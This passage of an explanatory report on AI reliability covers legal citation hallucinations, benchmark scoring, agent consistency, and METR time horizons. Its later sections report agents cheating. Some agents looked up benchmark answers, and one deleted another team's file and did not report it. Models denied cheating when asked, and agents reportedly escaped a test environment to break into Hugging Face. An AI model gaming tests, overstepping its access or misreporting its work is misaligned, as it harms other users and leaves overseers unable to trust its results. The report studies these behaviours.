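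Even a complete index would show only that a source exists. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for claims they don't support, so their rates are minimums. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should judge whether the source supports the claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date, which is harder to automate. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models. They then had GPT-5 look for the errors. With search tools, it found 84.4% of them, including 83.2% of misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of its alarms were correct.

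People make citation errors too. The same checking system found several in briefs lawyers filed before language models were in use, but Liu and colleagues don't give a human error rate.

### Court filings with invented cases

Some invented citations reach the courts. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. According to the database, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

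The database grew from about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026), but professional tools have also caused problems. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

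The quarterly count has recently started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but some of the decline could disappear as he adds older cases, because he evidently finds many decisions months after courts issue them. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

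Even a complete count would not give an error rate without a denominator. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, tries to calculate a rate by dividing about 955 American cases in the database by the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. The result is one in 41,000, or 4.6 nines per court case, which looks far better than any model's record in the tests above.

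But those 40 million cases include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only the inventions that a court noticed and wrote about. If people used AI in one case in ten, and courts caught one invention in 20, the rate per AI-assisted case would be 200 times as high, or about one in 200. Both shares are made up, and nobody has good figures for either. The British count has a further problem, because *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases by including suspected ones as well as confirmed ones.

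A count without a denominator can also move in the opposite direction from the error rate. If models invent citations half as often but three times as many people file the output without checking it, the number of bad filings goes up by half.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models invent things partly because researchers reward them for guessing.

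A language model first learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern it could learn. If the model can't distinguish the true date from other plausible dates, it will sometimes produce a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a version of this for models whose probabilities match how often things occur in their training data. For such arbitrary facts, the rate of invention should be close to the share of facts that appear in the data exactly once.

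Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

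p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | Either |
| 75% | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 | Decline |

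If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, answering at 60% confidence raises the expected score only when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it rewards a model for giving answers that have a 40% chance of being wrong. A user who needs 99% of answers to be right would want a penalty of 99 points.

The penalty for wrong answers can also decide which model ranks first. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a one-point penalty, Gemini leads by 54 to 46, and with a three-point penalty it would lead by about 45 to 2. Developers would presumably retrain their models to suit a new rule, which is what Kalai and colleagues want.

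The rule works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In the test on Saudi law and the GDPR, the models gave their invented citations an average confidence of 91%. Most of those citations would have passed a threshold of 80%, and a higher threshold would also have blocked many correct answers.

The argument also explains some hallucinations better than others. A model that doesn't know a birthday has to guess or decline, but a model summarising an article has been given the text. Westlaw's tool also had the text when it retrieved a case and reported the opposite of the decision. These errors look more like misreadings than guesses, and penalising guesses might do little to prevent them.

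Later evidence fits the idea that pressure to produce an answer encourages invention. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study from November, compared neutral prompts with prompts that signalled citations were expected and prompts that allowed the model to abstain. ("Reward hacking" means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure.) For legal questions, fabrication jumped when the prompt called for citations, partly because the models cited more sources. This is a direct effect of the prompt and doesn't establish that benchmark scoring taught the models to invent sources.

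## Whether language models and agents succeed every time

Most of the tests of summaries, legal research and citations gave a model one attempt at each task. But a language model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Whisper, for example, invented a sentence in one run and left it out of the next. An average over single attempts doesn't show how likely an agent is to handle the same request correctly every time, which an airline needs to know if it lets the agent issue refunds.

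### Three ways to count success

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, eight attempts give:

pass@1 = 0.9, or 1 nine

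pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ = 0.99999999, or 8 nines

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 0.2 nines

pass@8 is the right measure for work that a program can check, such as a formal mathematical proof, because the bad attempts cost only computing time. pass^8 is the right one when every attempt takes effect, as when an agent refunds eight customers with the same complaint.

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Real agents do some tasks reliably and fail others every time. The table shows three invented agents with the same average success rate.

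| Success rate on individual tasks | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 100% on four tasks in five, 50% on the rest | 90% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 can range from 43% to 90% if repeated attempts at the same task are independent. A result well above 43% means the failures cluster on particular tasks. This usually helps, because the agent's owner can find those tasks and give them to somebody else.

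Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan, who published a customer service test called tau-bench in 2024. In the test, an agent messages a simulated customer, looks things up in a company's database, and takes actions such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists even two of tau-bench's successors, τ²-bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, as legacy tests. Princeton has more recent results on the original, combined with results from a second benchmark.

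### Princeton's tests of 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues built agents from 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers tested the agents on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 with known faults, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

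The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random word selection in the models that allowed it, but outcomes could still vary because servers round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on how busy they are.

The study divides reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from safety-critical engineering:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs are in their outcomes, their steps and the resources they use.
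- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrive in a new format or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how rarely an agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

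Researchers found that agents' accuracy rose a lot over two years while their reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85.

The reliability score started much higher than accuracy and had less room to grow, which partly explains why it rose by only 0.16 while accuracy rose by 63 percentage points. The share of failed tasks fell by a factor of about four (from 83.3% to 20.0%), and the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by a factor of two (from 0.31 to 0.15). By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

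### The consistency score and what it implies

For each task, Princeton calculates the consistency of outcomes from p, the share of runs that succeeded:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An even split would score 0.

The study's preprint used a different formula, which contained an error. When a task had mixed outcomes, the formula divided one estimate of the variation between runs by a smaller one, so it always gave a negative score, which the program replaced with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four people independently reported the error to the team. Scores for outcome consistency ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint and now range from 0.55 to 0.87 in the tracker, although newer models and other fixes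 account for some of the change.

A high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent succeeds. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other 14, because it fails most tasks every time.

Accuracy and consistency together do put limits on how often an agent succeeded in all five runs. The most accurate agent has a consistency of 0.85, so it falls short of perfect consistency by 0.15 on average. A task with one odd run out of five falls short by 0.64. If every mixed task had one odd run, then:

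share of mixed tasks = 0.15 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 23%

all five succeed, if mixed tasks had four successes: 80.0% − 0.8 × 23.4% ≈ 61%

all five succeed, if mixed tasks had one success: 80.0% − 0.2 × 23.4% ≈ 75%

Tasks with a three-to-two split would give results between these two. So the agent succeeded every time on roughly 61% to 75% of tasks, or 0.4 to 0.6 nines. If all tasks had been equally hard, that share would have been 0.8⁵, or 33%. Most of the failures therefore came from tasks that the agent usually or always failed.

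The agent's confidence is a poor guide to which tasks those are. When Princeton researchers compared its confidence after successful and failed runs, the successful run had the higher figure only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the 15 agents reached 75%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

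On safety, the agents broke a rule in about 1% to 33% of runs, or 2 to 0.5 nines of reliability. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on tau-bench.

### Answers that the agents could look up

Between the preprint and the final version, the Princeton team found three ways in which agents could obtain GAIA's answers. The file containing a task's input also contained its answer, and agents had access to the folder. Some folder names revealed that the task came from GAIA. In many cases, agents went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answer.

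The team closed all three routes. It also fixed faults that had made the test unfairly hard, including missing software that caused agents to fail every task with an Excel file. The earlier GAIA scores were therefore too high for some tasks and too low for others. Differences between the scores in the preprint and the final version reflect changes to the test setup as well as to the set of models.

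### Sensitivity to rewording

An agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, then compared the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases with their accuracy on the original wording. The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. The most accurate agent kept 90%, which would lower its success rate from 80% of tasks to about 72%.

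Most agents handled broken tools better than new wording. When the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, ten of the 15 agents kept at least 98% of their accuracy.

Rewording also reduces accuracy on plain questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The paper attributes the drop to models having partly memorised the exam, because it found signs that at least 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data.

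If so, only part of the drop is real sensitivity to wording, which would affect any user. The rest corrects an accuracy figure that was too high to begin with, and a user whose request was never in the training data would not notice it. The same doubt applies to GAIA, whose answers are online. Testing repetition and variation fairly requires questions that models haven't seen.

### Humanity's First Exam

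Google DeepMind published such a test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. (This is a different team from the Kelly and colleagues who tested breast screening.) The test gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private.

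The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The main score is family pass^4. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, with four attempts at each of the four questions. The researchers ran every question six times, presumably to average over the different ways of choosing four attempts.

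The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They also solved every family at least once in four tries, so they had the ability. But on average they passed only 85.8% of families under the strict rule, or 0.8 nines per family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

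These results are much better than independent errors would give. For GPT-6.2 Astra:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

If Astra's errors were independent, it would have failed 30% of families, but it failed 7.6%, so the wrong answers must be concentrated in a few families. It gave 0.022 × 16 ≈ 0.35 wrong answers per family on average. All of them fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, so those families averaged about 0.35 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 4.6 wrong answers out of 16. Astra therefore has specific weaknesses, but it gets most answers right even within the families it fails. Someone who tried one of those questions once would probably conclude that Astra could answer it.

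With only 136 families, Astra's 92.4% could be off by four or five points either way by chance. Even if a model passed all 136, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 2.2% per family, or 1.7 nines of reliability.

### How the questions were chosen

The levels in these results depend on how DeepMind selected the seed questions. In May and June 2026, the researchers gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Reviewers then had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could solve it, and that a failure would look absurd.

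The exam therefore leaves out every easy question that the five models answered correctly in all 20 attempts. The 2.2% error rate applies to easy questions that had already caused errors, so the rate for easy questions in general must be lower, possibly far lower. Some seeds were probably included by chance. If all five models had a 1% chance of getting a question wrong, at least one error would still occur in 20 attempts about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

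The selection may also affect the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same developer, the exam contains more questions aimed at the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than at those of OpenAI's, which ranked first.

This objection applies less to the comparison between single and repeated tries, because both scores come from the same questions. The exam is good evidence that a model can know how to do something and still sometimes fail to do it, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens in ordinary use.

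People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, or one nine, according to Faisal. The best models make fewer errors. A fair human benchmark for the strict score would be the chance that a person gets all 16 answers right, which can't be calculated from a single-attempt average.

### Mistakes in reading pictures

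Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths, which accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, which accounted for 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

The exam also has more picture questions than text questions, 316 against 228. Per question, models went wrong about twice as often on pictures as on text, which is a clear difference but smaller than 73% against 27%. Errors on picture questions may also be harder to remove, because Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures.

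### Whether rising accuracy will be enough

Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect, though they accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ a lot in practice if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails at random.

An agent can succeed reliably on repeated attempts well before its accuracy is perfect. If attempts at each task are independent, an agent with an average accuracy of a has a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, of at least a⁸. At 90% accuracy that guarantees only 43%, but at 99.9% it guarantees 99.2%, however the failures are spread across tasks. In Princeton's scores, the four most accurate agents already have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87. The others, except the weakest, score no higher than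 0.73.

The guarantee covers only the tasks and wording in the test. An agent could be nearly perfect on the original instructions and still lose accuracy on paraphrases of them. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm the remaining failures do, or whether the agent can warn anyone about them. The most accurate of the 15 agents had the least informative confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues don't think language-model agents are on course for the three to five nines of reliability that they consider necessary. They expect each nine to be as hard to gain as the last, so they reject a straight-line extension of the recent trend, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years.

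Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Astra scored 97.8% on the exam, or 1.7 nines per answer, and would have to cut its errors by a factor of 22 to reach three nines (99.9%). It may already reach three nines on easy questions.

Agents are further from succeeding every time on realistic chores. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, a November test with 100 tasks such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Agents must work with messy files that sometimes include planted malicious instructions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks, or 0.4 nines per task. Across 12 models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check.

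Existing agent benchmarks are also too small to show that an agent has reached the target. A perfect record on tau-bench's 26 sound tasks would show only that the failure rate was below about 11% per task. Showing a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and an answer key accurate enough not to mark correct work as a failure.

### How often agents cheat

Sometimes an agent appears to succeed because it has cheated. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

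In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

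The table gives rates for five of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating | Nines per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.2 |

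The rates span nearly two orders of magnitude, and those of Google's two models differ by almost one, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its rate. The lowest rates are the least certain. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheated one time in five in one scenario and never in the other 24. Such a model would be quite safe for most work but unsafe for one kind. The scenarios presumably offer more temptation to cheat than ordinary work does, in which case the rates overstate how often agents cheat in normal use.

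Repeated attempts help with ordinary errors if somebody can check the results, but they make at least one case of cheating more likely. At 0.8% per run, the chance is 55% over 100 independent runs. A deleted file stays deleted even if the next attempt is honest, so pass^k is the relevant measure. Cheating can also distort the other measures, because an agent that fools the scoring program raises its measured success rate.

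*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked. A model that cheats once in 1,000 runs would count the same as one that cheats in half of them, so this result doesn't show how often each model cheats.

The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also mentions a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company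 Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

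## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong in a single attempt. In the simplest model, the task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability s, and one failed step ruins the whole task. If steps fail independently:

probability of completing the task = sⁿ

This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated attempts. An agent with two nines per step (99% success) would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰) and practically no 10,000-step tasks. The table shows how many nines per step an agent needs for each success rate.

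| Success rate on the whole task | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

At high success rates, each step of an n-step task needs log₁₀ n more nines of reliability than the task as a whole, so a task ten times as long needs one more nine per step to be equally reliable.

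The model underestimates success when an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programmers often recover this way, because they can see when code doesn't run. Voting among several attempts at each step can have a similar effect. But the model can also overestimate success, since an early misunderstanding may spoil many later steps, and some mistakes can't be undone. Measuring how well agents recover in practice requires data on tasks of different lengths.

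### METR's time horizons

Most of that data comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.) Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

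p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Both horizons are measured in human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

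A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. But a 50% success rate is only 0.3 nines per task, and the horizon at 80%, or 0.7 nines, is much shorter. The table shows three earlier models, with figures from METR, the philosopher Toby Ord and a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

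| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1/4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 1/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | a little over 1 hour | about 1/10 |

With ratios in this range, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours.

All these figures are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. How cheating is treated can also change the result a lot, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the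 horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody checks, so a 99% horizon would be more relevant to high-stakes tasks. METR doesn't publish one because its benchmark is too small. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, the same number that the rule of three gives for an error rate of 1%. METR's whole suite had about 230 in early 2026. The benchmark would also need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

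The curve fitted to a model's success rate by task length is least reliable for short tasks. It predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled when its results were changed so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve could now drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

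METR expects the 99% horizon to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days in the original study. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since both horizons come from one curve with two parameters and are not independent measurements. In the table above, the 50% horizon also grew twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew only four- or fivefold. METR changed its tasks and its fitting method in between, so the difference may not be real, but it does not suggest that the gap is narrowing.

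### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. This is the sⁿ model with minutes as steps, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its day-long tasks would complete only a quarter of its two-day tasks.

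The horizon for any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 0.99, the ratio is 0.01005/0.693, or about 1/69. A 27-hour horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of 23 minutes at 99% and a little over 2 minutes at 99.9%. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

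The half-life also gives a rate that can be set beside the targets in safety engineering:

0.693 ÷ 27 hours ≈ 0.026 failures per hour of human work, or 1.6 nines

SIL 1, the least strict industrial safety level, requires 99.999% reliability per hour of operation. The comparison with METR's tasks is loose because their length is measured in hours of human work rather than hours of operation, and most failures on them would not hurt anyone.

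Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. It predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.25 times as long, within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

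The fit alone doesn't establish that errors accumulate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and explains the data about as well as accumulating errors would. On that view, an agent fails a long task because the task is hard, and it might not be possible to split the task into easy steps.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

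Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task.

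For a given 50% horizon, a failure rate that declines over the task means more failures on short tasks than a constant rate does. The other horizons in the table are calculated from a 50% horizon of 27 hours under each curve, with the logistic slope set to match the Weibull curve at 80%.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
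| Logistic | 4.1 hours | 3 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 2 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves differ more when each is fitted separately to METR's data. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The data don't show which curve is right, since each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

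Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves can't show that an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. In an invented example, an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the others. It fails 28% of the tasks in the first hour. In the eighth hour it fails only 7% of the tasks it hasn't yet failed, because nearly all of these are the easier ones. The failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

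According to a reanalysis that Zhao cites, an agent's repeated runs of the same task either all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs failed independently, with odds set only by the model and the task's length. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on which task it gets, as it did in the repeated trials of customer service agents.

Zhao uses the repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within tasks. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the leading models in METR's newer dataset, two successes were typically as likely as one success on a task only about 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. But the result disappears when the analysis keeps only tasks with measured human times. Longer tasks might also be harder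 per minute from the start, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, researchers would have to test agents on several lengths of the same task.

The time a task takes people may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. If AI failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, it would fail roughly a fifteenth as often on the shorter tasks. This finding undermines any 99% horizon calculated from longer tasks, including the 23 minutes above.

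### The dispute over real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons measured this way greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's extrapolation of METR's chart, based on a combined benchmark score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the estimate for Google's:

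26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes at OpenAI

26.7 hours ÷ 177 ≈ 9 minutes at Google

These ratios look too large, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is almost as long as the 50% horizon that METR measured for the best public models in November. Naam also compares each company's own model with its internal results, which gives smaller but still very large ratios of 33 and 41. Those imply 80% benchmark horizons of six or seven hours, close to the top of the range calculated above.

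The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% (0.7 nines) of checks on training runs, but only 25% (0.1 nines) of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, 46% success at three hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Naam's figure of 12 minutes is much shorter, probably because the kind of task matters as well as its length.

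In its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved even where agents have automated parts of it.

Naam's critics objected that ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The second objection is hard to settle because Naam used little or no Anthropic data, as the company has not published comparable detail. Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If a tenth of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than a fifth were, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. The effect on the 50% horizon would be smaller, and the gap at 50% is still about tenfold, between METR's 27 hours and the two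 or three hours that OpenAI's figures suggest.

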